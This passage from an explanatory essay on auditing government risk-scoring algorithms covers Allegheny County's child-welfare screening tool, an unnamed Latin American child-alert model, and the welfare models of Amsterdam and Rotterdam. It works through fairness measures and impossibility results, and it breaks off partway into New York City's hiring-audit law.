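The data come from public services, so treatment from a private therapist isn't recorded, while the same treatment through a county programme may raise the score of the parent's child. A parent who relies on the county programme might reasonably decide to avoid treatment. Dropping these records also had little effect on accuracy. Removing any or all of the input groups the auditors tested lowered the AUC by less than 0.01.

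The county left some data out for more practical reasons. The second version omitted public-benefit records and most behavioural-health fields because their formats or definitions had changed since the training data were collected. For a time, then, whether a diagnosis counted against a family depended on whether the old and new codes matched. The third version uses mental-health diagnoses again.

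Race is apparently not an input. HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* lists it among the factors that feed into the score, but Rittenhouse and colleagues state that the model does not use it.

The auditors used AUC because the developers had trained the model to maximise it, and by that measure the probation records added almost nothing. But AUC may be the wrong test, because it covers the whole range of scores, whereas the county's most important rule applies only from 18 upwards. A model could keep nearly the same AUC and still give fewer endangered children scores that high. Before dropping the records, the county should also check how many children who were later removed from their homes would lose the high-risk label.

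### Records that never lapse

The auditors pay special attention to inputs that record whether something has ever happened. V2.1 included whether certain people on a report had ever been in the county jail or on juvenile probation, and other versions also recorded whether people had ever been eligible for public benefits. Jail history affected 65 per cent of reports about Black households and 40 per cent of the others.

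A mother who spent two nights in jail at 19, on charges that prosecutors then dropped, still has the jail record at 35 and can do nothing to remove it. The developers also used inputs that expire, such as the number of months a parent had spent in jail over the past three years, which returns to zero after three years out of jail. They could therefore have used a jail record that lapses.

Retraining without the "ever" inputs lowered the AUC from 0.739 to 0.737, the same small drop as before. On reports that named at least five people, the original tool recommended investigating 47.4 per cent of Black households and 30 per cent of others. Removing the inputs narrowed this gap only from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points. The other inputs presumably carry much of the same information, which would also explain why the AUC hardly changed.

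Some old facts should probably never expire. If a man seriously injured a child ten years ago, a screener needs to know, because a child living with him now may be in danger. But a yes-or-no entry for any time in jail does not distinguish him from the woman whose charges were dropped. The county could keep records of violence against children permanently and let the rest expire.

Researchers call the ability to change or contest a score "recourse". Families in Allegheny have little chance to contest theirs, since many may not know that the tool exists. Screeners cannot explain a score because they don't see the values that went into it. Allegheny County DHS acknowledges that some screeners have rerun the tool with slightly different data to work out what affects the score. Investigators never see the score, so it cannot prejudice them, but they also cannot tell a parent what the tool got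 wrong.

### Equally accurate models that flag different families

When the Allegheny developers compared methods for the second version, they found that equally accurate models disagreed about individuals, which researchers call model multiplicity. The table shows three of these models on the test data. LASSO is a form of regression that discards weak inputs, and the other two methods combine many decision trees.

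| Method | AUC | Reports labelled high risk | Share of reports ending in removal that had the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 0.760 | 23.8% | 53.7% |
| Random forest | 0.763 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| XGBoost | 0.758 | 26.2% | 57.4% |

Vaithianathan and colleagues note that the models identify different families as scoring above 17, but do not say how many. Suppose, hypothetically, that two models each flag 24 families out of 100, that each correctly flags 12, and that 16 families are flagged by both. Each model then flags 8 families that the other does not. Whether the 16 families flagged by only one model are investigated by default depends on which model the county bought, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer either.

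The developers chose LASSO after considering accuracy for the high-risk group and for Black and other children, and because a simple set of weights is easier to install and check. Those reasons are sensible, but a county might instead choose the model that uses police records least, or the one whose scores a parent can improve. The choice is about how government should treat people, and the public can discuss it without knowing any statistics.

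Multiplicity also weakens the usual defence of a controversial input, which is that leaving it out would make the tool less accurate and put children at risk. If a model without the input is equally accurate, the county has to defend the input on other grounds. The developers had already given up a little measured accuracy for a simpler model. LASSO has a setting that controls how strongly it discards inputs, and they picked the strictest value that kept the AUC within one standard error of the best result. They could have made a similar trade to leave out probation records.

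Other choices had even less justification. In their 2017 report, which the auditors quote, the developers described one cut-off for selecting inputs as "rather arbitrary" and based on "trial and error". Developers have to pick some number, and these were unusually candid about it. But the cut-off could determine whether a parent's psychiatric diagnosis counted, and nobody outside the project was asked to approve it.

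### The county's case

The county's main defence is that screeners did badly without the tool. Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, an older web page, reports an analysis in which screeners dismissed 27 per cent of the highest-risk cases and sent investigators to 48 per cent of the lowest-risk ones. The analysis is partly circular, because the model itself defined which cases were high risk. But screeners could already look up the same records, with little guidance on how to weigh them and often too little time, so removing the tool would not remove a parent's jail record from the decision.

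The developers also tested the score against records from the main children's hospital, rather than only against the agency's own actions. The odds of a hospital visit for an injury were 1.73 times as high after a high-risk report as after others, which is good evidence that the score is related to real harm. The link was weaker for Black children (1.41) than for others (1.89), so the label is less informative about a Black child's risk of injury. As a check, the developers tested whether the score predicted cancer, which it should not. It did not for children overall, but among non-Black children the odds of cancer were 1.68 times as high after a high-risk report. This difference was statistically significant and makes the injury results somewhat less convincing.

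Several studies have compared racial disparities before and after the county introduced the tool. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) summarises work that the county commissioned from researchers at Stanford. They estimated that the Black–White gap shrank by 32 per cent for investigations, 92 per cent for cases opened afterwards and 100 per cent for removals within six months. Only the 92 per cent figure was statistically significant. The county's April 2024 review of research repeats all three figures without mentioning that two of them were not significant.

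Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool was introduced, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a White child. After it was introduced, the gap narrowed by 3.3 points. It also narrowed among reports with the same risk score, most of all at the highest scores. The gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, or 48 per cent, though that estimate was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The county's review had quoted a fall of 73 per cent from an earlier draft of the study.

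Two of these three researchers disclose that they built the tool and still work with the county. The county's evaluation summary still lists an earlier version of their study among "other independent studies". The paper has since appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and its method is reasonable, but work by people with less at stake deserves more weight. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that the tool did not significantly change disparities. It also found that screeners often overrode the tool when a technical fault produced wrong scores, which is encouraging given automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated systems. A randomised trial in Larimer County, Colorado, which Rittenhouse and colleagues cite, found that access to a similar score reduced both hospital visits for children's injuries and racial disparities, though only 4 per cent of the children involved with the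 agency there were Black.

So the tool probably did not widen the racial gap in investigations, and may well have narrowed it. That does not refute the audit, because the evaluations compare the tool with unaided screeners, while the auditors compare it with other versions of itself. The tool could be an improvement on unaided screening and still include inputs it does not need.

The gap can also narrow even though Black households get the label more often. Suppose unaided screeners investigate 70 of 100 high-scoring Black families and 60 of 100 high-scoring White families. If the default raises those numbers to 80 and 78, the gap falls from 10 to 2, and 28 more families are investigated. Rittenhouse and colleagues found a similar pattern. Fewer high-risk children of either race were screened out and then removed within six months, and the tool seems to have added more high-risk White families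 than Black ones to the investigations.

Whether this is progress depends on how one sees an investigation. If investigations protect children, White children had been missing out on that protection and the tool helped them. Someone who sees an investigation mainly as an intrusion by the state will see 28 more families put under suspicion. Rittenhouse and colleagues take the first view because they think leaving a child in serious danger does great harm. Their measure of error assumes that children are removed only when they are truly maltreated, which they acknowledge is not always true.

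The county had not commented on the audit by the time it was published, although the auditors had written to the county twice. The county has published replies to a book and to an Associated Press article about the tool, but its 2024 review of research does not list the audit among its references. The county still uses the tool. Allegheny County DHS's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years, although the model predicts removal from home.

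### A child-alert model in Latin America

In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe a national system in which the same confusion between harm and official action was worse. Their organisation, Eticas, audited it in 2019 and 2020 for a Latin American ministry they may not name. The model used 280 variables and data on 3.9 million children. Each month it gave local offices in pilot areas lists of children to help, with alerts for those at or above the 95th percentile of risk.

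The government presented the score as a child's risk of having her rights violated, but the model predicted whether she would enter a protection programme that separated her from her family. The auditors found that this target was chosen from five candidates because the model could predict it best. As with the health-care score, a convenient proxy left out people whom the system had failed to serve, because a child whose abuse never reached the agency appears in the data as not separated.

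The reported AUC was 0.94, far better than Allegheny's. But separation affected only about 3 children in 1,000, and at the threshold for an alert the model detected 73 per cent of them. If alerts go to exactly the top 5 per cent, the counts for 100,000 children are as follows:

| | Separated | Not separated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 219 | 4,781 | 5,000 |
| No alert | 81 | 94,919 | 95,000 |
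| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

The model misses 81 of the 300 children, and only about 4 per cent of its alerts concern a child who will be separated. A caseworker who has heard that the model is "94 per cent accurate" would not expect either figure. A high AUC is easy to achieve when most of the other children were never close to separation.

The model is useful, since 5,000 children picked at random would include only about 15 of the 300. Allegheny's model ranks children less well, yet in the developers' tests more than 40 per cent of the reports it scored as high-risk ended with a child placed outside the home. This is mostly because the base rate was higher. Allegheny scores families whom somebody has already reported, and the developers tested their model on cases that the county had investigated.

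Galdon Clavell and Magaard recommend telling caseworkers the detection rate instead of the AUC. This would warn them about the 81 missed children but not about the 4,781 alerts, so caseworkers need both numbers. How much the alerts matter depends on the response, since an unnecessary offer of a nursery place does little harm but an unnecessary investigation could frighten a family badly. Some of the 4,781 alerts may also concern children who need help even though they were not separated from their families.

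The auditors also found problems with the inputs. The model had 40 variables about mothers and only 15 about fathers. Children were almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction if a relative had passed through the child-protection agency, a factor that is hard for a child to change. The developers had left out indigenous status, but indigenous children still received higher risk predictions, and the omission made this disparity harder to monitor. The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although the developers had excluded them from its training data.

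Eticas had broad access because the international institution that paid for the system asked for the audit. That institution also controlled the report, which Eticas delivered in March 2020 and which remains unpublished. Outsiders cannot check the findings because the country has not been named. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also have an interest in showing that more audits are needed. They do not know whether the ministry adopted any of their recommendations, and they assume the model is still scoring children.

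## Amsterdam's welfare check and the choice of a fairness definition

The city of Amsterdam let journalists examine its welfare model, Smart Check, before officials had finished testing it, whereas Eticas could not publish its audit. Smart Check scored applications for welfare benefits and flagged those that investigators should look at. The city chose a definition of fairness, tested the model against it and corrected the model when it failed. The city still found bias when it tried the model on real applicants in 2023.

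Amsterdam had reason to be careful. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts how the Dutch government used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and it resigned over the scandal in 2021. When the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for documents, code and data in January 2023, the city complied immediately. The newsroom's reporters were used to fighting for a year or more over such requests.

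### How Smart Check worked

Caseworkers in Amsterdam review every application for benefits and can send suspicious ones to the investigations department. Investigators can request bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced, and applicants may wait longer for their money. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. City officials wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a higher share of investigations. They projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection, because the city reclaims benefits it should not have paid.

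The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. The label also depends on what officials concluded about the people they chose to investigate, so it partly measures official behaviour, as do the removals that Allegheny's tool predicts.

The model used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, which essentially adds up a separate contribution from each input, so anyone who has the model can see how much an extra address raises the score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's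 entry in the national Algorithm Register, one investigator would check whether the flag was justified, another would investigate, and an official from a different department would make the final decision.

This openness about how the model worked was not enough to show whether it was fair. Reading the model can reveal that extra addresses count against an applicant, but finding out which groups' honest applications it flags requires records of what investigators found for each group.

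### What the people on benefits said

The city consulted its data-protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all approved the project. It also consulted the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, which wanted the project stopped.

City staff first presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021. The council gave its formal advice in March 2022. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, summarises three objections. Members thought it discriminatory to treat facts such as a person's year of birth as signs of fraud. They considered it disproportionate to process so much personal data when, by their figure, only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. They also objected to the city using algorithms on its residents without transparency or democratic control.

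The developers responded by removing age and some other inputs. That resolved the complaint about birth years, but the other objections were about whether the city should build the model at all, so changing the inputs could not resolve them. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, told the journalists that everyone on the council opposed the model. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have approved it, because its members were so afraid of another scandal.

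The charge of disproportion is the hardest to assess. Caseworkers already screened every application, so a model that sent fewer people to the investigators would have made the system less intrusive. But the council had little reason to assume the model would do so, and its members would bear the consequences if it did not. Research on benefit recipients elsewhere suggests that procedural safeguards would not have persuaded them. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which even a right of appeal only slightly increased recipients' trust in AI.

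The complaint about democratic control was well founded. Elected city council members learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, after years of development. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, said they were "being informed" and had no vote. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, questioned Smart Check's purpose and asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.

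### Four measures of the same model

Amsterdam had to define bias before it could test for it. It chose to equalise the false positive share, which is the percentage of a whole group that is wrongly flagged. Officials reasoned that needless investigations do harm, so each community should bear the same burden. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency.

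Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first version of the model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model is harder on non-Dutch applicants by three of the four measures. The exception is the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, which is higher for Dutch applicants.

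The size of the bias also depends on the measure. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged according to the false positive share (17.68 against 13.70), but 70 per cent more likely according to the false positive rate, which covers only people whose applications were in order. The journalists' methodology defines both measures correctly but later makes them easy to confuse by using "false positive rate" for the false positive share, the measure that the city was equalising.

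The choice of definition matters to honest applicants. Suppose the city had met its goal exactly and wrongly flagged 13.7 per cent of all applicants in each group. In these data, only about 40 per cent of non-Dutch applicants had applications that were in order, compared with 53 per cent of Dutch applicants, so the false flags would have fallen on a smaller share of the non-Dutch group. An honest non-Dutch applicant would have had a 34 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged, and an honest Dutch applicant 26 per cent. The city's definition would have counted this as fair. The gap would mostly disappear in a population where nearly all applications were in order, because the two measures would then be almost the same.

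### Why the measures disagree

Those percentages of honest applicants come from the published figures. The false positive share and the false positive rate have the same numerator, so dividing the share by the rate gives the proportion of a group that should not be flagged. For Dutch applicants this is 13.70/25.86, or 53 per cent, so the base rate is 47 per cent. For non-Dutch applicants it is 17.68/43.88, or 40 per cent, so the base rate is 60 per cent.

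An identity published by Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connects the measures:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

FPR is the false positive rate and p is the base rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct, or one minus the false discovery rate. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of true cases that the model flags. The identity follows from these definitions. True positives make up p × TPR of the group, and there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive. Multiplying the two gives false positives as a share of the group, and dividing by 1 − p gives them as a share of the people who should not be flagged.

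With Amsterdam's figures, the terms are:

| | p/(1 − p) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Non-Dutch | 1.48 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

Non-Dutch applicants had the higher false positive rate, even though the model's flags were more reliable for them. Greater reliability on its own would have given them the lower rate, but the model also caught a larger share of the true cases among them, and true cases were more common among them to begin with. Together, these two differences outweighed the effect of reliability.

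Suppose the developers had given both groups the Dutch values for PPV and TPR, so that flags were equally reliable and the model caught the same share of true cases in each group. The false positive rate would still have been 43 per cent for non-Dutch applicants (1.48 × 0.66 × 0.44), against 26 per cent for Dutch applicants, solely because the groups' base rates differ.

### The dispute over COMPAS

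Chouldechova worked out the identity's consequences because of an argument about American courts. COMPAS is a commercial score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, and judges in several states have consulted it. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they later reoffended. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as White ones to have been labelled high-risk, and White defendants who reoffended were more likely than Black ones to have been labelled low-risk. Northpointe, COMPAS's maker, replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups.

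MIT Technology Review's *Inspecting Algorithms for Bias* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Krishna Gummadi as saying that both sides were right. ProPublica had compared error rates, while Northpointe had compared predictive values. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 people, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of White defendants reoffended within two years. If the positive predictive value (PPV) and true positive rate (TPR) were the same for both groups, the identity linking these measures to the reoffending rate would make the false positive rate for Black defendants 1.63 times as high. The reported ratio was higher, at "almost twice", because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended than of the White defendants who did.

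Chouldechova showed that when base rates differ between two groups, a tool whose flags are equally reliable in both cannot also have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. This assumes the tool makes some false positives and catches some true cases. Developers can equalise any two of the three, but the third will then differ.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves, before anyone applies a threshold. They considered three conditions:

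- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who score 0.3, 30 per cent turn out to be true cases, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: true cases have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who are not true cases have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold together only if the two groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. Let x be the average score of true cases and y the average score of everyone else, and suppose that both are the same in each group. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to y = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − x). If the base rates differ, p/(1 − p) differs between the groups while x and y do not. The equation can then hold for both groups only if x is 1 and y is 0, which is perfect prediction.

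The proof does not depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it applies equally to caseworkers and judges. It also takes the base rates as given, but an auditor should be more cautious about them. These datasets, for instance, count reoffending only if officials learned of it. Amsterdam's figures of 47 and 60 per cent describe people whom officials had chosen to investigate. If caseworkers had referred every slightly odd application from Dutch applicants but only the worst ones from other people, the base rates would differ even if both groups made mistakes equally often.

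### Correcting the model

The city tested its first model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's chosen measure, non-Dutch applicants fared worse than Dutch ones, and applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. Men were 14 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

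Nationality was not an input, so the developers could not delete it. Instead, they reweighted the training data, which changes how much each past case counts when the model learns. In an invented example, 60 of 100 past non-Western cases were investigation-worthy, compared with 45 of 100 Western ones. Counting each of the 60 as 0.8 of a case and each of the other 40 as 1.3 gives weighted totals of 48 and 52. Slightly raising the weight of the 45 Western cases and lowering that of the other 55 gives the same totals. Both groups then have the same weighted rate, so training no longer leads the model to treat inputs that merely go with a non-Western nationality as signs of error.

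In the city's tests, the reweighting removed most of the gap in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants, and between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. But it substantially widened the gap in the false discovery rate. The journalists also found that full-time parents, whom the first model had wrongly flagged more often than other people, fared even worse afterwards.

The city had not looked at parents at all. It had chosen both a fairness measure and which groups to protect, but only the measure got much discussion. It corrected the model for nationality but did not try to correct the bias against men. De Zwart warned officials that a model that treated migrants fairly on average could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) generalises this worry by proving that no finite checklist of fairness criteria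 can certify that a model is fair, because groups can still differ in ways the list does not cover.

Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who wrote a report on these methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, has a similar complaint about optimising for a number. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, she says developers can equalise a selection rate in countless ways, many of them unrelated to the reason for wanting equality. For example, reweighting by nationality also changes the scores of Dutch people who have moved house often.

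### Does improving one measure always worsen another?

The journalists concluded from the reweighting that, when base rates differ, reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition", and they describe this as mathematically guaranteed. This fits what happened in Amsterdam, but the theorems do not support a claim this strong. Chouldechova and Kleinberg's group proved that certain gaps cannot all be zero at once, but not that closing one gap must widen another when none of them is zero, as was the case in the city's first model.

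To see the difference, suppose the city had exempted one in six of the non-Dutch applicants whom the first model flagged, chosen at random.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch, first model | Non-Dutch, after the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | 44.2% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% | 14.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 36.6% |
| True positive rate | 44.4% | 59.2% | 49.4% |
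| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The lottery shrinks four of the gaps and leaves the fifth unchanged. It would be a bad policy, since it treats people differently by nationality and overlooks faulty applications at random, but a claim about what always happens must hold for bad policies too. A model with better information could also narrow several gaps at once by making fewer mistakes about everyone.

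Researchers have found less artificial ways to do this. Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, adjusted the outputs of finished models to reduce the gaps between groups in flagging rates, error rates and predictive values at the same time, and report that performance fell only slightly. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, point out that public agencies rarely need exact equality. They worked out which combinations of error rates are possible when an agency tolerates small differences, then looked for models that achieve them in five real datasets. They found many with similar false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values across groups, even when base rates differed moderately. This was easier when the agency could select only a few people.

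That last finding deserves some suspicion, because differences in percentage points look small when the percentages themselves are small. Take Amsterdam's two base rates and suppose that a stricter model catches 30 per cent of true cases in each group, and that its flags are right 70 per cent of the time for Dutch applicants and 75 per cent for non-Dutch applicants. By the identity, the false positive rates would be 11.4 and 14.8 per cent. A city that tolerated gaps of five percentage points would pass this model on all three measures. Yet an honest non-Dutch applicant would be 30 per cent more likely to be flagged than an honest Dutch one, and 30 per cent is the figure that first alarmed Amsterdam. The same model can pass or fail depending on whether the city compares differences or ratios, and that choice is another value judgement.

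Even so, Bell's group is right that officials shouldn't use the theorems to justify improving one measure and ignoring the rest. Amsterdam could have looked for a version of the model that did tolerably well on several measures.

### The pilot

In 2023 the city piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the city's own pages give an April start.

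The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men. It also sent more people to investigators than before, though it was meant to send fewer. It was no better than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved a closer look, although in earlier internal tests it had been 20 per cent more accurate.

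The city's account is more favourable to the model than the journalists'. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists' account of its performance is better supported, because they obtained and published the pilot's results. They also report that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which left the city without a direct comparison, although Pulitzer Center describes a caseworker reviewing each application in parallel.

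"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the pilot's results on bias. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If the shares were 20 and 24.4 per cent, chance would be a much less likely explanation. A pilot of this size could reveal a large disparity, but it could hardly show that the model was fair.

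Nobody has established why the direction changed. The developers had set the weights to close a gap in one set of cases, and applicants in 2023 may have differed from those in the earlier data. The pilot wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often, as the city had found its caseworkers did. The same department's staff judged which flags were justified, so their habits could have affected both results.

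De Koning wanted another 12 months of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. The city council endorsed his decision the following April. The city estimates it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The city returned applications to the caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but never corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objects that this was also a decision, though nobody treated it as one. He has a point, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in its welfare process. But his argument is weakened because the model did not do better than the caseworkers at anything.

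### What a threshold of 0.56 meant

If Smart Check's scores had been real probabilities, a cut-off of 0.56 would have meant, by the threshold formula, treating a needless investigation as 1.27 times as bad as a missed faulty application (0.56/0.44). That weighting would fit the city's stated aim of investigating fewer people.

But the scores were not real probabilities. The training data came from past investigations, so more than half of the cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people on benefits. A model trained on such data will overestimate the risk of ordinary applicants.

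A rough correction shows the size of the effect. Assume that half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, that 7 per cent of real applications are, and that the two sets are otherwise alike. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 1.27 to 1 in the training data. Among real applicants, the odds are lower by a factor of 0.07/0.93, or about 0.096 to 1, which is a probability of just under 9 per cent. Investigating at 9 per cent treats a missed faulty application as about ten times as bad as a needless investigation, nearly the reverse of the city's stated priorities. To get odds of 1.27 to 1 among real applicants, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

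The true figures are uncertain because the 7 per cent counts the people caseworkers flagged, not those who deserved to be flagged. But the direction of the error is clear, and it fits the pilot, in which the model flagged too many people. The journalists thought a higher threshold could easily have fixed the excess flagging, but it would not necessarily have removed the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The reweighting had also, by design, moved the groups' scores in different directions, so the same score could afterwards mean different risks for Western and non-Western applicants.

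### An audit that the city ran for the auditors

Amsterdam gave the journalists several versions of the model and its documentation, but European data-protection law barred the city from sharing real applicants' records. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the journalists instead wrote tests and sent the code to city officials, who ran it on the real data and returned only totals. These were confusion matrices for eight ways of dividing the applicants, such as by gender, citizenship or parenthood, across three datasets and for the model before and after reweighting.

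The outsiders discovered the bias against parents because the arrangement let them decide what to ask. An auditor given only the city's own bias report could have checked its arithmetic but would have learned nothing about parents.

The main weakness is that the auditors had to trust the city. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that officials could have supplied wrong or invented numbers, though it saw no sign of this, and the results largely agreed with the city's unpublished internal reports. Auditors can catch some careless errors by checking that the total number of flagged men and women equals the total number of flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, but this would not expose invented numbers that were consistent. An independent body that held the data and ran the code would be a better safeguard.

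A less obvious weakness was that the city could not fully reproduce its own work. Officials could not recreate the original split between training and test data. Their new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in the city's published bias report by more than rounding could explain, though the conclusions were much the same. Without the records, the journalists could not trace the cause. Having only totals also made unexpected results slow to investigate. To test de Zwart's worry about migrant women, the auditors would have had to write new code and ask the city to run it.

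From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank everyone on benefits by their risk of fraud, and it investigated roughly the 1,000 highest-scoring people each year. The model had 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. After nearly two years of requests, Lighthouse Reports obtained the source code and the finished model. The city refused to release the training data but later disclosed it by accident in the code of a web page of charts.

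The journalists had the model on their own computers, so they could run any test without asking permission. To isolate the effect of gender, they made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and compared the scores. They found that being a woman, being a parent or speaking poor Dutch raised a person's score. They also found that Rotterdam had written a script to check for such disparities and never used it.

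The journalists who examined Rotterdam's model did not have the results of investigations for each group. They could show that the model scored women higher than men, but not whether it was wrong about women more often, so they could not calculate any of the error measures debated in Amsterdam. The Amsterdam journalists could calculate all of these measures, but only from numbers the city provided.

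Rotterdam suspended its model in 2021. Rotterdam's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *reexamining benefit recipients*, says that the city looked into an improved version but concluded that it could not currently develop one that fitted its policy.

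## New York City's hiring law and the choice of what an audit measures

New York City's officials chose a fairness measure that independent auditors must apply to private employers' hiring software, whereas Amsterdam's officials chose one for their own welfare model. Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

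Here many of the value judgements are in the audit itself, because whoever decides what auditors must measure also decides what they may ignore.

### Which tools the law covers

DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the tools that need an audit as those that produce a simple output, such as a score, tag or ranking, and for which a computer has worked out at least some of the inputs and their weights. A points system that a manager wrote by hand is exempt, much as Robodebt might have fallen outside a law limited to artificial intelligence.

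For the law to cover a tool, the employer must also rely on its output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions. If an employer gives a software score 40 per cent of the weight, and an interview and a written test 30 per cent each, the tool needs an audit. If each counts for a third, the tool doesn't need one, although it may still decide many people's applications. The law firm Proskauer reads the rule the same way.

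Employers judge for themselves whether their tools meet this definition, and outsiders can't see how much weight a score carries. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), adds that the law does not apply to software that searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply, because those people are not yet candidates. The law would therefore not require an audit of a tool that invited only men to apply.

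### What the auditor calculates

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate by dividing the number selected by the number who applied. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If an employer advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.40/0.50, or 0.8. The auditor calculates these ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Asian women.

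Many tools give a score and leave the selection to the employer. The auditor then finds the median score of the whole sample, calculates the share of each group that scored above it, and divides those shares in the same way. But the employer may use a very different cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the ratio at the employer's cut-off is 4/16, or 0.25. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) tested a language model that rated job candidates and found that changing the cut-off could even change which racial group did better.

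Comparing selection rates instead of rejection rates can also make a gap look smaller. If a tool passes 95 of 100 men and 85 of 100 women, it rejects women three times as often as men, but the impact ratio for women is 0.89, which looks close to equal.

The auditor must not have helped build or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. But DCWP does not approve auditors, and a vendor may commission the audit of its own tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An auditor can do all the required calculations from a spreadsheet of outcomes, without running the tool or learning what it predicts.

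### What the law leaves out

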